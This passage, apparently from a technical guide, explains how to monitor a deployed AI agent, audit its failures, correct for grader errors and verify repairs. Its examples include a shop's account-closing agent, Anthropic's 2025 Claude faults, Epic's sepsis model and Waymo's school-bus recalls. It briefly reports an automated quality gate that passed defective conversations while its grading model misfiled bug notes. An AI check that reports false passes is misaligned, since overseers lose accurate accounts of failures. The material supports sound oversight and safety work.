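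People also approve by habit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in the company's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate didn't fall. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own data is at risk.

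Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

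Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, affects experts too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

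An employee who sees the agent's choice of account first may make the same mistake. The shop could instead show the employee the conversation and the list of accounts, and ask which one the customer meant before comparing the answer with the agent's choice. It should also keep the number of reviews low. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex. An employee who finds two mistakes among 12 closures a month has good reason to read each one, but an employee who must review 2,000 conversations to find the same two will probably stop reading them closely. The shop could measure the employee's catch rate with planted fakes, as it does the grader's, and audit samples afterwards to find some of the mistakes the employee misses.

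### Falling back to a simpler system

When a check blocks the agent, the customer still needs help. Control engineers have a design for this situation called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Like Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel system, it pairs a complex controller with a simple, thoroughly tested one that takes over when necessary. Engineers first work out the set of states R from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. A switch then applies this rule at every step:

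use the complex controller if every state it could reach before the next step is in R; otherwise use the simple controller

In an aircraft, the simple controller would take over before the plane reached a speed or angle from which it couldn't recover. The engineers have to be right about the simple controller, the switch and R, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, so they can replace it without repeating the safety analysis.

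For the shop, the simple controller could be an ordinary web form that lists the customer's accounts, lets the customer choose one, and suspends it for 30 days before deleting it. A suspended account is in R because employees can restore it, but a deleted one isn't, so the agent should never be able to delete an account directly, even when the deletion passes every check.

Unlike a flight computer, which can measure speed and angle, the shop's software can't measure what a customer wants. The switch should therefore depend on facts that a program can verify, such as whether the customer has more than one account or whether the output check has timed out. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a less abrupt alternative, which uses data from a policy known to be safe to determine how freely a new policy may choose its actions. Its guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, applies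 to average risk.

The 30-day suspension also protects customers who confirm a closure by mistake, provided they notice within that time. The shop should email them when it suspends the account and again before it deletes the account. A customer who misses both emails and needs a washing-machine receipt six weeks later will not be able to recover it.

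## Monitoring live use for new and changing failures

The shop now suspends accounts for 30 days before deleting them, so employees can undo a wrongful closure if they find it in time. Monitoring can therefore prevent some harm as well as measure it. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought of before release and known failures that have become more common.

### Deciding what to record and audit

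The shop should start from the database's log of closures, because a faulty agent may close an account without mentioning it. For each closure, the team needs the conversation, the accounts that the lookup tool returned, the number of the closed account, and whether each runtime check ran and its result. It also needs the versions of the model and instructions so that it can trace a failure to a change. It should later add any subsequent events, such as a complaint or a request to restore the account.

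Suppose the team audits 10,000 of the month's 2 million conversations at random. If the agent is exactly at its limit, two of the 2 million contain a wrongful closure, and the audit has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. Repeated monthly, the audit would find its first case after about eight years on average. If the team instead audits all 10,000 closures, the audit will include both cases. The model grader can read all 10,000 and pass the ones it flags to a person.

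Auditing only closures would miss other harms, such as the agent revealing one customer's address to another. To look for these, the team can divide the month's conversations into groups, audit the riskier group more heavily, and weight the results to recover the overall rate:

estimated rate = Σ (Nₛ ÷ N) × (failuresₛ ÷ nₛ)

Here N is the total number of conversations, Nₛ is the number in group s, and nₛ is the number the team audits from that group. The table shows an audit of 10,000 conversations for leaked personal details, using a model's risk scores to form the groups.

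| Group | Conversations | Audited | Conversations each one represents | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All others | 1,980,000 | 5,000 | 396 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 40 leaks in 2 million conversations, or 20 per million. Without the weights, ten leaks in 10,000 audited conversations would look like 1,000 per million. A simple random sample of the same size would probably have found none. But by the rule of three, finding no leaks among 5,000 low-risk conversations means there could be nearly 1,200 in that whole group. The audit gives a good estimate only if most leaks are in conversations with high risk scores.

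Pinterest measures harmful content in a similar way every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. The company wants to know what share of views go to posts that break a given policy. It samples posts with a probability that rises with their views and their risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every viewed post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample, and the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling:

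estimated rate = Σ (viewsᵢ × violationᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (viewsᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here violationᵢ is 1 if post i breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance of drawing that post. For the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Relying too heavily on the risk score can widen the margin of error. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the margin almost three times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the margin of error grew by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

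### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader misses some failures and flags some harmless cases, so the rate it reports differs from the true rate r. If c is its catch rate and f its false alarm rate, then:

reported rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders:

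r = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

The formula works well for common failures. If a grader with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is about 10.1%. For wrongful closures, false alarms again far outnumber the real failures. With two wrongful closures among 10,000 conversations, the same grader would flag 1.018% of them. The formula recovers the correct count of two only if the shop knows the false alarm rate almost perfectly. If the shop thought the rate was 0.9%, the formula would give 13 wrongful closures, and if it thought the rate was 1.1%, the formula would give minus 9.

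*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the correction becomes negative whenever the reported rate is below the false alarm rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because c − f is then close to zero. More labels would help, but to measure a 1% false alarm rate to within 2 in 10,000, people would have to grade about 950,000 harmless closures, and the shop would need nearly eight years to carry out that many closures. Having a person review every flagged closure takes much less work and removes most of the false alarms. If the person confirms two, dividing by the catch rate gives an estimated total of 2.2.

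The formula doesn't help if the grader never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a generated batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model had written notes about possible bugs in 125. It filed nearly all its notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice" because its form had no category for them. The gate ignored the grading model's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule. So when the shop plants fake failures to test its grader, it should also check that an alarm reaches an employee.

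### What can change after release

The failure rate can rise because customers make different requests, because the right response to a request changes, or because the system changes. Each cause requires a different measurement.

| What changes | Example in the shop | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The shop buys a competitor, and more customers have two accounts | The share of customers with two accounts |
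| The right answer | The shop starts to let families share accounts, so one member's request no longer justifies a closure | New grading under the new rule |
| The system | The supplier updates the model without notice | A fixed set of test conversations, run every day |

The fixed set is useful because its inputs never change. If the agent's answers to those inputs change, and repeated runs rule out chance, something in the system must have changed. But the fixed set can't show that the right answers have changed, because its labels still follow the old rule.

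### Control charts

Wrongful closures are too rare to reveal a change quickly. Even if the true rate stays at two a month, about one month in seven will have four or more by chance. The team should therefore also track more common events, such as closures of all kinds, which average 333 a day. If closures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 18.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses that would look harmless on their own:

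Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's count, μ is the usual average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The shop would subtract μ + k = 333 + 9 = 342 from each day's count, add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it became negative. Suppose the agent closes 360, 355, 362, 350, 358 and 366 accounts over six days. No single count is unusual, but the running total rises to 18, 31, 51, 59, 75 and 99. If the threshold were 72, the chart would raise an alarm on the fifth day.

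The software company SAS defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. The table compares three alarm rules for the shop, assuming that daily counts follow a bell curve.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect 18 extra closures a day |
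|---|---|---|
| More than 387 closures in one day | 2 years | 44 days |
| Cumulative sum above 72 | 11 months | 8 days |
| Cumulative sum above 90 | 2.6 years | 10 days |

The cumulative sum detects this small shift much sooner than the one-day rule, although the one-day rule would catch a sudden doubling just as fast. Real closures also vary with weekdays and sales, so the shop should compare each day's closures with a forecast instead of a fixed average.

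False alarms add up across charts. If the shop ran 20 independent charts with the threshold of 72, it would get nearly two false alarms a month. Each alarm should go to a named employee on duty who can switch off the agent's account-closing tool. At Pinterest, the system alerts an on-call employee when the weekly rate moves by more than the smallest change the data can reliably detect. Before accepting that a rise is real, staff label the same posts again and have experts check the ones that affected the estimate most.

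### Betting that something has changed

A control chart requires the team to choose what to count in advance, but a new failure may involve something nobody has thought to count. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let a program choose as it goes. Before each new conversation, the program studies the earlier ones and picks a feature that it predicts will be more common from now on. It then bets imaginary money on that feature. Its return depends on how the new conversation compares with a reference set from before any change:

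rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − average of fₜ over the reference set

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λrₜ)

Here Xₜ is the new conversation, fₜ measures the chosen feature, λ is the size of the bet and M is the program's total wealth. The program gets one new unit of money before each bet and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches a threshold.

Suppose 10% of conversations in the reference set mention shared accounts, and the program bets that customers will mention them in new conversations. With λ at 0.5, each conversation that mentions one multiplies the program's wealth by 1.45, and any other conversation multiplies it by 0.95. If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the program's expected wealth stays the same. If the share has risen to 40%, the average multiplier is 1.15, and the wealth grows quickly.

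When nothing has changed, the program's expected wealth grows only by the one unit it receives for each conversation. It therefore needs at least 10,000 conversations on average to reach a threshold of 10,000, whatever bets it makes. If the shop monitored only conversations that end in a closure, it would get at most about one false alarm a month. Raising the threshold to 120,000 would reduce that to one a year. In the example above, the higher threshold would delay detection of the change by only about 20 conversations, though the delay would be much longer if the change were smaller.

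The guarantee is exact only as the reference set becomes very large, but Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in their experiments. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest version of their method had a language model suggest yes-or-no questions, and it learned to check whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It beat a monitor that the researchers had set up in advance to look for ambiance, because their description of ambiance had translated poorly into the numbers that the monitor used.

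The reference set that new cases are compared with should stay fixed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how methods that compare each new case with all earlier cases gradually add cases from after the change to the reference set. The new pattern then starts to look normal, and the evidence of a change weakens.

### Why drift and harm can come apart

Zhou and colleagues also applied their method at the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors edit clinical notes drafted by an AI system. They compared notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the model. Their method detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed target, but the change was an improvement. The drafts were more concise, doctors made fewer edits to restructure them or remove unnecessary material, and many rheumatologists said the notes were better. An automatic rollback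 triggered by drift alone would have restored the worse version.

Harm can also rise without visible drift in the inputs. Impostors who wrote like ordinary customers could double the shop's wrongful closures while the inputs looked almost unchanged. Monitoring inputs is still useful because correct labels often arrive late or never, and without them a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time.

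A more direct approach is to track the failure rate itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many labels from a model with a few correct ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated rate = model's rate on ungraded cases + (true rate − model's rate) on graded cases

Suppose a model grader flags 1.0% of conversations as containing a wrong answer about delivery times. In a sample that people have also graded, it flags 1.2%, but people find wrong answers in 0.7%. The corrected estimate is 1.0 + (0.7 − 1.2) = 0.5%. The monitor raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

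The researchers tested the monitor on a small question-answering model by introducing questions the model couldn't answer. The average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the correct labels did so at about step 530. In a test on images, a monitor with no correct labels never raised an alarm.

The gain over using correct labels alone was modest, and these errors were far more common than wrongful closures. A thousand human-graded closures would probably include no wrongful ones, so they would provide little data for the correction. The method also averages over the whole period since launch, so a fault that began after a year of good service could take a long time to show. The method suits common errors, but the shop still needs to audit every closure.

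### The three faults that degraded Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. One of them, the routing error described earlier, began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change to how the company balanced traffic raised the share of misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests to as much as 16%. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%.

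A second fault began on August 25, when a misconfiguration made some servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. In the same week, a code change exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The bug sometimes made the servers drop the most probable next word, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. Anthropic reported the share of requests affected only for the routing error.

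The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers check answers by hand, and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer can still end up correct. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

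Users noticed the problem first, but their early complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase with the traffic change. They deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, a month after it began. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The shop could mark every change on its complaint charts, including routine server changes that nobody expects to affect answers.

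### What hospitals learned from a sepsis model

A system can also perform badly at a particular site from the first day, without any drift. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an external validation by University of Michigan researchers found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

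Later studies found broadly similar results. They often measure accuracy as the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering about 920,000 cases and got 65%, compared with Epic's range of 76% to 83%. Results varied between sites, from 47% to 83% in the validations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

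In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with accuracy of 82% to 92% on the same measure. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site in which patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

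The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's alarm threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, even though Epic had tuned the model to each site's past data. The shop should be just as cautious about a threshold that its supplier set using data from another company's customers.

Many hospitals still don't monitor the AI tools they use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use and recently increased its monitoring, but notes that few other reports describe practical experience.

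Automation can remove the people who used to notice mistakes. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays on its own, radiologists no longer see the ones it wrongly calls normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the system reports as normal. It argues that reports of harm are not an adequate substitute because people report few problems with medical devices. A random sample would measure common errors well but would miss rare ones, just as the shop's random audit misses wrongful closures.

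### Finding failures nobody expected

Complaints can reveal problems that no chart was tracking, as they did at Anthropic, but they are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of views going to harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some people don't report content they went looking for. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The shop could make it easier to complain by putting a "restore my account" button in the email it sends after each suspension. It could also call a random sample of customers who don't press the button.

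Another way to find unexpected problems is to group similar conversations without having employees read them all. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, works in roughly this way. For the shop, the steps might be:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names, addresses and account numbers.
2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
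3. A model gives each group a short description, such as "customers confused about which account the agent means."
4. The software discards groups with too few customers, so that a description can't identify anyone.
5. Employees look for groups that are new, growing or linked to complaints.

The fourth step protects privacy but hides rare failures. If a group needs at least 50 customers, two wrongful closures a month would never appear as a group. Customers' confusion about their accounts, which causes these closures, might appear because it affects far more people. The team could also group only the complaints, with a lower minimum group size and fewer employees allowed to see the results.

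According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also acknowledge that patterns in one AI system's conversations may not hold for another's, and that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intended. A group of conversations described as "customers closing old accounts" could therefore include one from an impostor without anyone noticing.

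### Privacy, late outcomes and split records

Detailed records make failures easier to trace but put customers' privacy at risk. Removing names may not protect customers, since the time and details of a request can still identify them. At Anthropic, privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The shop could let the model grader read every closure but show employees only the flagged ones, and record each time somebody opens a transcript.

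Outcomes often arrive late. Suppose that, in the past, 40% of customers who eventually complained about a closure did so within a week. Two complaints about last week's closures would then suggest about five in total, though an estimate from so few complaints is very rough. When a customer never complains, the shop has no outcome to record, and it shouldn't count the silence as proof that the closure was correct.

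The evidence may also be divided between companies. The shop knows which account the agent closed and whether the customer complained, but only the supplier knows which server answered and whether the model had changed. Rao and colleagues report that developers often don't know how customers use their models, and that privacy law or contracts can prevent companies from sharing logs. The shop could attach a random identifier to each request so both companies can find the same event without sharing the conversation. Its contract could also require the supplier to announce model changes.

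Both companies need to keep their records long enough to investigate late complaints. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, it won't have them when a customer discovers in the sixth week that the shop deleted the wrong account.

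## Responding to incidents and showing that a repair works

Suppose a customer tells the shop that the agent closed the wrong account, and the records confirm it. The shop has to protect other customers, find out why it happened, repair the agent and show that the repair worked. The last step usually takes longest, because when a failure happens twice a month, the shop has few chances to see whether it has stopped.

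### From the first complaint to a repair

To contain the harm, the employee on duty first switches off the agent's account-closing tool and sends customers who want to leave to the web form. The shop also pauses the deletion of suspended accounts. With 10,000 closures a month and a 30-day wait, about 10,000 accounts are awaiting deletion at any time, and others may be there because of the same fault.

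Before anyone edits the agent or rolls it back, the team saves a working copy of the faulty version. It also secures the shop's records of the closure and asks the supplier to keep its logs. Poor records can hide the cause of a failure. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) describes a cash register in a bar that displayed "System over-stressed" when its printer had run out of paper. Hatton also warns against assuming that software worked because it left no trace of a failure.

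The team then ranks the incident by how bad the harm is, whether employees can undo it and how many people it could affect. An incident in which employees restore the account the same day would normally rank low. If the same fault could have suspended thousands of accounts overnight, the incident should rank high even though only one customer noticed. The team uses the ranking to decide who has to work on the problem and how long the account-closing tool stays off.

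To find the cause, the team reruns the saved conversation and changes one condition at a time. Suppose the agent picks the wrong account in 40 of 200 runs, but in none of 200 when the lookup tool lists the accounts in the opposite order. The order of the list is then part of the cause. The confirmation message is also part of the cause, because it asked the customer to type "yes" without naming the account.

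Finding a fault gets harder as more happens between it and the visible failure, a gap Hatton calls the diagnostic distance. Hatton and a colleague once spent three months, on and off, tracing a small difference between two computers' results to one line in a program of more than 70,000. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent misreads a tool result early in a long conversation and the failure appears only much later.

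The team also looks for the same cause elsewhere. An agent that picks the first account on a list may also pick the first saved card for a refund. Old records may include other customers who were harmed. If 1% of closures involve customers with two accounts, six months of records contain about 600 such closures, which one person could read in 30 hours.

To make the repair, the team could edit the agent's instructions, ask the supplier to retrain the model, or change the software around it. The safest option is probably to change the software so that it asks the customer to pick the account.

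### How much one failure changes the estimate

Suppose the shop thinks its repair either cut wrongful closures from 2 a month to 0.1 or did nothing. Each day's result changes the odds that it did nothing. If wrongful closures happen independently and at a steady rate, the odds are multiplied by:

after a quiet day: e^(−(2 − 0.1) ÷ 30) ≈ 0.94

after a wrongful closure: 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20

It takes about 47 days without a wrongful closure to offset the evidence from one wrongful closure. If the shop initially gives a 50% chance that the repair did nothing, a month without a wrongful closure lowers that chance to 13%, and a wrongful closure the next day raises it to about 75%. Each day without one is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because even an unrepaired agent gets through most days without a wrongful closure.

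Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't, provide more data. For example, the agent selects the wrong account, but the customer notices the number and cancels. Suppose the shop records 40 near misses a month, or about nine a week. If the repair did nothing, there would be less than a 1% chance of recording two or fewer in the first week after it. A week without a wrongful closure would be much weaker evidence that the repair worked, because 63% of weeks would have none even if it did nothing.

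Counting near misses helps only if they share a cause with the harm. An impostor with a stolen password won't cancel an account closure on seeing the account number, so a fall in canceled closures doesn't measure the risk from impostors. The count also depends on people's willingness to record near misses, and it may rise just because the shop has asked employees to look for them.

Some cities keep a similar log for driverless cars. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had recorded 230 problems since 2023, including near misses, collisions and blocked traffic. In 2024 the city recorded only two crashes involving a self-driving car, although federal figures are higher.

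### Why a repair is hard to prove

Replaying the failed conversation shows only whether the repair works there. If the repaired agent picks the right account 200 times in a row, the rule of three puts its failure rate on that conversation below 1.5%. But other customers will word the request differently. An instruction for handling "my old account" may not help with "the account from my last job," so the team has to test many versions of the request.

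Retraining can also replace one failure with another. Suppose the supplier trains the model to be more cautious about closing accounts. The agent may then question a customer who reports a thief, and leave the account open while the thief spends the store credit. A test for wrongful closures wouldn't reveal this, so the team needs to rerun its tests for every hazard on its list.

A month without wrongful closures after the repair is released may be luck. The table shows how likely the shop is to see none if the repair did nothing, and if it only halved the rate.

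| Time without a wrongful closure | The repair did nothing (2 a month) | The repair halved the rate (1 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 37% |
| 2 months | 2% | 14% |
| 3 months | 0.2% | 5% |
| 6 months | Less than 0.001% | 0.2% |

Two months without an incident are good evidence that the repair did something, but it takes three months to rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that the repair only half worked. The shop must also leave the agent unchanged and keep its grader working during that time.

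Teams often make repairs after an unusually bad month, which makes the repairs look more effective than they are. If wrongful closures average two a month and the shop acts after a month with five, there is a 95% chance that the next month will have fewer than five even if nobody changes anything. The shop should compare the results with its long-run average, not with the month that prompted the repair.

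### When a repair may not be worth making

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in the company's software caused failures. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) reports that some faults caused a failure every 18 months, but more than half did so less than once in 1,500 years. Engineers could have removed over 60% of the faults and still reduced the failure rate by less than 3%.

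Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came early in a program's life, from fixing a small number of faults that caused frequent failures. Repairs can also go wrong, and Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven was itself faulty.

Suppose the shop finds a fault that wrongly closes an account once in 100 million conversations, or once every 50 months. Repairing it would prevent an average of 0.02 wrongful closures a month. If editing the agent's instructions had a one-in-seven chance of introducing a fault that wrongly closed one account a month, the edit would add an average of 0.14, seven times as many as it prevented. The shop would do better to record the fault and leave the agent alone, unless it can make the repair in a small program that it can test thoroughly. The one-in-seven figure comes from conventional software, and the risk of editing a language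 model's instructions could be higher or lower.

A rare fault can still be worth repairing if it affects many computers. A fault that surfaces once in 1,500 years on one computer would surface about 67 times a year on 100,000 computers. Each customer would have little reason to install the repair, but the company that answers all the complaints might want it installed. A fault that could kill someone may also be worth repairing, even if it almost never surfaces.

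### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless cars provide a well-documented example of a repair that didn't end the problem. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 based on a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras. The district found violations that its bus drivers hadn't reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's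 self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in wide use from mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release, so the failure came from a combination of old and new software.

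Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed an urgent software repair in stages between November 5 and 17. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

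The school district was already disputing that the repair worked. Austin ISD's letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the repair, since installation took until November 17.

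The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals." The employee answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the board published while it was still investigating the probable cause. The software might well have passed a test that left out the remote employee,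 because the car drove on only after the employee gave the wrong answer.

By early March the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo, according to The Texas Tribune. If each violation led to one ticket, there were six more violations in the roughly 12 school weeks after the November letter, compared with about 18 expected at the earlier rate. Such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance, so Waymo's changes probably helped, but they didn't solve the problem. A district police official told the newspaper that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Every Waymo car with the same software can repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software.

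In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's record around school buses was ten times worse than that of human drivers, and he asks how anyone can trust that its fixes are real. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA hasn't concluded that the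 repair failed.

Both statements could be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year to collect later incidents. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. An absence of citations is weaker evidence that the repair works than an absence of violations, since the first case in Waymo's own records didn't lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer vacation.

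Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars in another case. In April 2026, six of them drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put interim measures in place. In May, seven cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began to resume freeway driving in late June, after updating the software. Because Waymo had lifted the first restriction before it understood the cause, its cars could still enter construction zones in other ways. The shop could make the same mistake by switching its closing tool back on as soon as the agent handles the original conversation correctly.

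### What companies must monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI safety components in certain products. An agent that closes accounts at an online shop normally wouldn't count as high-risk. Driverless cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle rules.

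Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

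These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems defined by their use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under a separate duty in Article 55.

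The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A plan might cover retraining an X-ray program on images from a new scanner. This helps less with unforeseen faults, because the repair may fall outside the plan and require a new review. Plans are optional, but manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days.

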